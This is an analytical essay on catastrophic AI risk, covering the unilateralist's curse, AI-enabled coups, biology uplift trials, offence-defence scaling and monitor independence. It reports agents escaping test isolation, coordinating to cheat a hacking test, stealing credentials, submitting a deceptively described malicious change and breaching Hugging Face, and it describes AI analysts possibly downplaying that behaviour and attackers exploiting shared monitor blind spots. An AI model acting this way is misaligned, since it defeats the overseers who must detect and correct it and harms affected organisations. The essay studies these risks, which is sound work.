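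Some people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves, so punishment doesn't deter them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 worldwide.

At a rate of one in a million, however, a random group of 10,000 people has only a 1% chance of including such a person. Malice on its own is therefore a large risk mainly when millions of people have the means to do harm. But the people who have the means may not be a random group, because those who want to do harm will look for them, and anyone can find a model that is free to download.

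The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom considers a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive in a world with such bombs. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

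Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how destructive the technology would be. Suppose devastation could require anything from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance that there are enough of them is 65%, and with 4,000 it is 60%. Halving the number helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000.

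Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn explains well what it would mean for a technology to be too dangerous for the present world, but it gives no estimate of how many black balls there are. Bostrom's account also allows that AI might supply protective inventions that close a vulnerability. His paper covers the population picture too. In another of his scenarios, a much worse version of global warming, many ordinary people each do slight damage for their own benefit, and together they devastate civilisation without anybody from the apocalyptic residual being involved.

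### Good intentions and independent judgement

Someone who acts alone for the common good can also cause a disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which every member wants the best for everyone and any member can take an action that affects them all. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the planet cools. In AI, the members might be developers with similar models, each deciding whether to publish its model's parameters.

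In their mathematical model, each member estimates the action's true value, *V*, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *V* be −1, so the action is harmful, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A member then acts only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* members acts is

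1 − 0.841ᴺ.

This gives 50% for four members, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. The members are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and their average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows. But the most optimistic member determines what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

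Malicious people are a danger in Bostrom's scenario because so many people could act, whereas here a tiny group is enough because each member is so likely to act. This result depends on the harm being hard to recognise. If *V* were −4 instead of −1, the chance that at least one of the twenty members would act would be less than 0.1%. The curse therefore applies better to publishing a model whose abilities nobody fully understands than to publishing an obvious weapon.

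Developers also read much of the same research and may consult the same evaluators, so their errors are not independent. If all twenty made the same error, the chance that at least one would act would be 16%, the same as for a single developer. In practice the chance is between 16% and 97%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence or put the question to a vote. With five members and a *V* of −1, a majority vote reduces the chance of action from 58% to 3%. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the group's bias, since height is unrelated to optimism.

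Members who can't communicate can each require a higher estimate before acting. If the values of possible actions are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four members should act only when their estimate is above 1. That reduces the chance that the group mistakenly takes an action with a true value (*V*) of −1 from 50% to 9%. The group would still take an action with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time.

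The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often benefited the world. As the essay points out, Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this in their 2016 paper. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that past societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right amount.

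The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to every disagreement, but it is weaker when a mistake would be permanent. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A published AI model is more like the rabbits than the Pentagon Papers, because its developer can't recall the copies and other people can develop them further.

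### Insiders at the leading developers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Someone who controls the most capable AI systems would not need a public recipe to do this, and the risk would not depend on there being many other potential attackers.

Coups have always required many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot of fifty people has an 8% chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 77% chance. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle.

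Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and armies might then buy it because it passes their tests. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

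The group of possible plotters is small, but each would have a much better chance of success than a member of the public. Twenty insiders who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a given year, and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try, produce a yearly risk of 1%, which background checks on the public would not reduce. The risk is the same from 10,000 members of the public who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding.

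The argument describes a possible future more than the situation in October 2026. Armies still consist mostly of people, and AI systems can't yet run a country. Insiders can exploit exclusive access only if their systems are far ahead of those their opponents could use. A hidden loyalty requires less of a lead, because an insider can install it years before the model controls anything important, but the loyalty then has to survive testing and updates.

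One participant in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily have people supervise it at the same time. This is plausible, since the coup succeeds by removing the people who could refuse to go along with it, and they could also have refused to go along with the AI.

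### One system, many copies

For a misaligned system, *n* can be the number of tasks it performs. If a model carries out ten million long tasks a year, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1%.

Copies of a model are also much more alike than people are. They have the same parameters, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to thousands of others. This makes the total number of failures less predictable. A model might go years without an incident and then fail in many places at once, perhaps after a change in its tools or instructions. The copies could also help one another, which separate human attackers rarely do.

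These are reasons to treat one widely used model as a single actor, but they don't show that any existing model would start a catastrophe. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted that there was no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological-weapons project, obtaining biological materials or releasing a pathogen. It said the more immediate question was whether AI makes it easier for people who already want to do harm to do it.

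### Who has the means

Very few organisations, and no lone individual with a grudge, can afford to build a leading AI model from scratch. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

Individuals don't have to train a model, however. They can use a leading model through a company's service, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. They can also download an open-weight model and run it with no one watching. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. With a gap of four to seven months, a dangerous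 ability that first appears in a closed model in January would be available to download between May and August.

These gaps are averages, and a particular ability could take longer to appear in open-weight models, especially if their developers deliberately leave it out. The largest of these models also need expensive hardware, though people can rent it. Even so, an ability that only the staff of a few companies can use may become available to much of the public in less than a year.

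In 2023, Bengio noted that users had needed only a few months to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, and predicted that any hacker would be able to add their own instructions to an open model. He added that AI was not yet powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions. Access has developed much as he predicted, so the dispute is now mostly about whether the models give an ordinary person a realistic chance of causing harm on that scale.

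### Why lone attackers have failed

The historical record is fairly reassuring. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare. David Manheim, founder of a non-profit that works on resilience to large-scale risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it, and "they're busy". The few people who do want to commit it rarely have the necessary biological expertise and resources.

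The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s but killed nobody, partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, which was terrible but far from a threat to civilisation. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons. In 2001 someone sent virulent anthrax through the American post and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, so the attacker who had the necessary skill was probably an expert insider.

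Few groups have made a serious attempt, so the record is weak evidence of how likely a future one is to succeed. If twenty groups had made serious attempts, each with a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would cause one. The failures also come from a time when attackers had to supply their own expertise.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, explains the failures with a simple calculation. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, from obtaining materials to deploying the weapon. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that they all work is less than 1%. She argues that AI helps substantially with only one of the difficult steps. The others require equipment and skills that take years of laboratory work to learn, so making a few steps easier leaves the overall chance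 extremely low.

The result depends on the attacker having only one try at each step. With three tries, each step works 87.5% of the time and all seven succeed 39% of the time. Patience therefore greatly improves the chance of success, but lone attackers often seem to lack it. Some steps also can't be repeated safely, because suspicious purchases attract attention and a failed attack brings the police. But an assistant that keeps an attacker going after failures and explains what went wrong could matter more than Olvera's calculation implies.

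The separation between motive and skill may have protected people even more than the difficulty of the steps. If only 100 of the 10,000 actors in the first example have the necessary skill, and they are certain to succeed if they try, the average success rate is still 1%. But if these experts are a hundred times less likely to try than everyone else, the yearly risk is 0.01% instead of 1%. If AI then gives each of the other 9,900 actors only a 1% chance of succeeding when they try, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 1%.

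In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei made much the same argument about people who are malicious but otherwise average. Experiments can test whether AI gives novices that skill.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus was one that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the other 76 to use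 only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

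AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group than in the internet group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

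The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference to the complete sequence. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Modest improvements at each step could also compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 71% (1.42 times as high), the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 9%. The trial found no such compounding over its three core tasks, but it was too small to rule it out.

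About 6% of all participants completed the core tasks without any training, which is perhaps more than you would expect from the usual account of tacit skill. But they had considerable help that a lone attacker wouldn't have. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. Participants never had to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing or turn a virus into a weapon.

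The reasons for the poor results matter for predicting what newer models can do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also made many mistakes, especially with DNA sequences and the choice of materials. An analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models can correct that problem even if they can't teach manual skills.

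AI already helps much more on computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested only work done on a computer, so its result doesn't conflict with the laboratory trial.

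Novices using a model may also do worse than the model alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a set of difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. People who don't know the subject may ask the wrong questions or fail to recognise a good answer. An agent that plans the work and only needs the person to carry out instructions might reduce this gap.

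Robots could also do some of the physical work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, whose AI agents and two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such a laboratory and would have to get past the people who run it. Automation would therefore reduce the need for hands-on skill but make access to equipment a bigger obstacle.

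The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The results are an even poorer guide to cyberattacks, which require no laboratory and let an attacker try again within seconds.

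## Whether other AI systems can stop a harmful one

Human guards can't keep up with an attacker that tries again within seconds, but other software can. LeCun's second machine and Zador's protector robots were early versions of this idea. Much of the later optimism about rogue AI also relies on the argument that a harmful system will be one among many and that the well-behaved majority will contain it.

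Other AI systems can contain a harmful one only if four conditions hold. Somebody has to detect the attack in time to stop it. The defenders need abilities and computing power comparable to the attacker's. Stopping an attack can't take vastly more resources than launching one. The defenders also have to be reliable, which includes not all failing for the same reason. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only 66%.

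### The cost of defence at different scales

The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Military theorists have often described it as a fixed ratio. On this view, if a $3 million army can barely defeat $1 million of defences, a $6 million army should barely defeat $2 million of defences. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) questioned that assumption. In their models, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

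One model describes a land invasion across a border with ten crossing points. Each point has room for one division per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at a point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it and gets 0.8 of a division through. With three divisions each, the attacker gets 1.2 through. With five each, the defender has half a division at every point, and nothing gets through.

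The other model is closer to AI. Some software contains *N* flaws, both sides search for them at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, it is back to 9, and if both find everything, it has none.

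The hope that many good systems will contain a bad one is a hope about unequal efforts, which the same formula covers.

| Flaws the defenders find, out of 100 | Usable flaws for an attacker who finds 10 | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 100 |

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and defenders find and fix 50 of them. An attacker who finds two at random can still expect one to work, even though the defenders found 25 times as many. The defenders' greater numbers become decisive only when they have found nearly all the flaws.

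The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for flaws does defenders little good because attackers will rarely have found the same ones. Under the model, he is right when defenders put in little effort, since finding 10 of the 100 flaws eliminates only a tenth of those the attacker has found.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding software flaws as an increase in both sides' investment. They think automated search could favour either side at first, but should favour defence in the long run if the tools can find most of a system's flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. It would also help defenders if the two sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. If both sides found flaws in the same order, a defender who searched as hard as the attacker would leave the attacker no flaws to exploit.

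But finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. A leading AI model's ability to find flaws doesn't protect a clinic that hasn't updated its computers for two years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection about organisations that lag behind in security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long run assumes that defenders invest, and an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

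### Evidence on cyberattacks and biology

Nobody seems to have directly measured the balance between attackers and defenders for attacks that use AI. Some of the available cyber data measure confidence, such as a World Economic Forum survey presented in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which asked 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their answers may be well informed, but they don't measure how much a defender has to spend to stop an attacker.

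The term also has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do or how difficult they are. It concludes that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, and that the goal is to shift the balance towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for someone choosing what to build, but it doesn't help determine whether the world can tolerate one harmful system, which depends on where the balance is now and how quickly it can move.

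The *International AI Safety Report* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biology, and that AI may increase it. One possible reason, given in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A leading developer's head start would then help little with defence. It would also help little if models approached the limit of what is possible in a field, because attackers' models would soon be as good as defenders'.

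Responding to a biological threat also takes longer than fixing software. A software company can send a fix around the world in a day, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. An AI system that designed the vaccine in an afternoon would remove only part of that delay. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a million-fold in 100 days if nothing slowed it.

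### Independent defences and shared flaws

Suppose 100 hospitals, power companies and laboratories each have a defence that stops an attack 99% of the time. If an attacker tries each target once and the defences succeed or fail independently, all of them hold 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the attacker breaches at least one 63% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, each defence would have to hold 99.99% of the time.

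If all 100 targets use the same defence, and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of any breach is only 1%, but a failure breaches all 100. The average number of breaches is one whether the defences are shared or independent. Independent defences are better if society can absorb the loss of a few targets but not of all of them at once. If a breach at any one target would be catastrophic, as it might be at laboratories that store dangerous viruses, the shared defence is safer, provided it is as good as the separate ones.

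Independence is always an advantage for monitors that watch the same AI system. If each of three monitors misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1% of attacks. If they are copies with the same flaw, they all miss the same 10%, so two of them add no protection.

Real monitors will usually fall somewhere between failing independently and failing on all the same attacks. Suppose three monitors share a blind spot that covers 2% of attacks, and each independently misses about 8% of the rest. Each misses about 10% overall, but together they miss just over 2%, about twenty times as many as fully independent monitors would. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help. An attacker that has learned where the blind spot is can use it every time, so the monitors could miss far more than 2% of its attacks.

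In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun suggested that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives of the others. He compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where a generator produces fake images, for example, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that such critics tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the generator settles on a narrow kind of output that gets past it. An AI system that monitors others would have the same weakness if it never changed.

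The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example of monitoring with a possible shared bias. The outside investigators had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

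Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong pointed out a footnote about one of these analyses. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst had played it down intentionally, but a shared tendency to excuse such behaviour would weaken monitoring just as much as deliberate collusion would.

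### Seven hundred agents that didn't stop each other

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best available evidence on whether copies of a model restrain one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

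According to METR, agents joined the attack because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Zador's protector robots would do nearly the opposite. The agents had rules for restraining each other, including holds and vetoes, but used them mostly to stop one agent from disrupting another's work. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but the others continued. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that an agent central to the attack had vetoed a plan to manipulate people, so the agents apparently had some limits.

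However, these agents were a poor sample of well-behaved AI systems. None of them had the job of guarding anything, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The agents that found the message board had often been looking for ways to cheat. The result therefore doesn't refute LeCun, who had in mind machines built solely for defence. But it counts strongly against assuming that a group of similar systems will police itself because most of its members are harmless when working alone.

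The attack also showed some difficulties of working in a large group. Agents impersonated each other by accident, ignored holds and overwrote each other's work. In the period METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they wanted. They had also misunderstood the test. They already had a way to produce correct answers but held back because they expected a check for cheating that OpenAI wasn't running. Evidently, even seven hundred capable agents can put enormous effort into a mistaken plan, which gives defenders more time than a perfectly coordinated attack would.

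### Who noticed, and how long it took

OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes the detection step by step. Agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

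On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

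OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about its agents' activity inside its own infrastructure, but it did not connect them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

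Hugging Face stopped the attack in about two days, which was too slow to prevent the intrusion because the agents needed only about eleven hours to get from first reading its files to running their own code on its servers. The developer took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible, nearly eight weeks after the first sign that something was wrong.

Defence may not be the only reason the attack ended, either. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR classified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face therefore faced a much weaker attack on the last day than it might have.

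OpenAI concluded that organisations need several independent controls and that no single control should be considered fully reliable. It also said that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident didn't test its best defences. Its claim about the public safeguards is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in the claim being true, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check how well the safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

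The breaches by Anthropic's models took longer to become public. The company disclosed them on 30 July, although the tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

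In another case, reported by Business Standard in August 2026, a human maintainer (someone who decides which changes enter a software project) rejected malicious code during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. This is encouraging, because a maintainer's judgement is unlikely to have the same blind spots as a language model's. But agents can write changes much faster than a maintainer can read them.

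Such cases don't show how often harmful systems get caught, because the list contains only the cases somebody noticed. Even if fifty incidents had all been contained, the failure rate could still be about 6% per incident. They would also be weak evidence about systems with different aims. METR found that when the July agents planned to tamper with their records, they wanted to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read. A more capable system that wanted to avoid detection wouldn't leave such a record, and defenders have had little practice against a system like that.

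Investigation is expensive too. METR estimated that analysing the incident took about $400,000 worth of AI use over six days, which OpenAI supplied free. If all of it had gone on the 1,300 agent records, that would be roughly $300 per record. A company running millions of agents couldn't examine each one this closely, so it would have to decide in advance which ones looked suspicious.

### When one project is far ahead

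Most of these calculations assume that attackers and defenders have roughly similar abilities. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that assumption on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI system able to improve its own design would keep getting better at improving itself until a single project had overtaken the rest of the world, possibly within weeks or less. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans ended up with vastly more power.

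Hanson thought this unlikely because progress usually consists of many small improvements by many people. Ideas leak, companies buy what they can't make, and a system needs a huge stock of specific knowledge that no single project can produce. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group of innovators took over the world either time.

They disagreed largely about how a system's abilities affect its rate of improvement. Suppose two projects have capabilities of 1.1 and 1. If both grow at the same percentage rate, as they would if they drew on the same pool of ideas, the leader stays 10% ahead. Suppose instead that each project's growth rate is proportional to its own capability, and that a capability of 1 corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 100% a year. After about eleven months (0.9 years), the leader has reached 110 and the follower only 10.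 A few days later the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips, electricity or experimental results would have to slow it down at some point. Much of the dispute is about whether that would happen before or after the leader became unstoppable.

So far, the leading AI systems have come from several large companies that are often only months apart. That looks more like Hanson's picture than like a small project suddenly getting far ahead of everyone else. But Yudkowsky's argument is about AI systems that can do most of the work of improving AI. People still did much of that work during this period, so the evidence from it can't settle whether he is right.

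In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A project with one could become a *singleton*, a single top-level decision-maker for the world with no effective rival. Bostrom argued that the outcome depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the usual gap between competitors. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together, but if it took days, the first might finish before the second began.

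The same lead in time can therefore mean very different gaps in capability. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Even if Hanson is right that everyone's growth accelerates together, defenders could still face an attacker far more capable than they are.

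The offence-defence balance determines how large an advantage must be to be decisive. The July attack is a small example of a defender surviving without the attacker's technology. Hugging Face had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack, but it controlled its own servers and could revoke access to them. That advantage will shrink if an attacker can find flaws that no available defender can find, a possibility that Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model leaves out. A lead is also decisive only if its holder uses it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to conquer the world, although Bostrom thought that an AI system might lack many of the inhibitions that restrain human governments.

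### Defences that can't turn on anyone

Bengio noted in 2019 that protector robots may themselves have faulty objectives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different kind of defence in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". His examples include better air filtration, early detection of epidemics and software mathematically proven to have certain properties.

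Buterin's case is partly political. If attack is easy, people can protect themselves only by giving someone the power to find and stop every dangerous person, and whoever holds that power may become a danger themselves. Nobody has to decide who is dangerous if defence is easy. He cited Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer and, he suggested, helped it stay free.

Such defences avoid several weaknesses of the other containment examples in this section. An air filter doesn't have to identify an attacker or match its intelligence or speed, and it has no objectives that could be wrong. Different measures also tend to fail for different reasons. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters that halve transmission would reduce this to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks then prevented 40% of the remaining infections, the number would fall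 to 0.9 and the outbreak would die out, whether a person or an AI designed the virus.

But the distinction between defensive and offensive technology is often unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of tools that find flaws in software, which can help attackers as well as defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, giving both sides a better tool helps the attacker until the defenders have found about half of the flaws. A filter is much less useful to an attacker, so Buterin's argument is more convincing for some technologies than for others.

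Filters and rewritten software also take years to install. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered the risk that superintelligent AI might arrive before the defences were ready. He discussed being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time, to give people longer to prepare. Such a cut would need the cooperation of the governments and companies that control the hardware, including those leading in AI.

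## How competition and single actors affect each other

A company in the lead would give up a great deal by agreeing to such a cut, and its rivals would want proof that it had complied. Protection against one dangerous actor therefore depends partly on how everyone else is competing. One actor can also change the competition, either by starting a contest nobody wanted or by permanently winning an existing one. The view that competitive equilibrium matters and Bengio's worry about a single harmful system can both be right, and sometimes both apply to the same catastrophe.

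### Competition produces more dangerous actors

The formula for rare actors, 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ, uses fixed values for the number of actors (*n*), each actor's yearly chance of making an attempt (*p*) and the chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*). Competition between developers can change all three.

Competition gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. A company without rivals could keep a dangerous capability to itself for years. If five companies are a few months apart, each loses customers by withholding what the others sell, and the least cautious one decides how many people get access. A company that has fallen behind may also publish its model's parameters, since giving away a second-best product costs it little and hurts the leader.

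Competition raises *p* by leading developers to take fewer precautions, as they do in most of the race models when under pressure from close rivals. If the actor is a misaligned system, *p* is the chance that it attempts something its developer never intended, which depends partly on how long the developer spent looking for faults.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actors, the yearly risk was 1% when one attempt in a hundred succeeded. If competition triples the number of actors and doubles the chance that each one tries, the risk rises to almost 6%. But companies also compete to sell defences, which lowers *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Better defences would have to cut *q* to a sixth of its earlier value to cancel the increase, and whether they could depends on the offence-defence balance.

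The evidence that real-world competition reduces safety margins is suggestive at best. For example, Anthropic decided in February 2026 to make any pause depend on its lead over competitors, but we can't infer from that decision how much more likely an accident has become.

Reducing competition wouldn't remove the risk from single actors. If one company had the only powerful systems, fewer members of the public could misuse them, but the company's insiders would have a better chance of carrying out an AI-enabled coup.

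### One release can start a population

If Bengio's lone builder releases a system that copies itself, he doesn't have to stay involved. Selection in the ecosystem then acts on the copies, and the outcome soon depends on how well they survive and spread.

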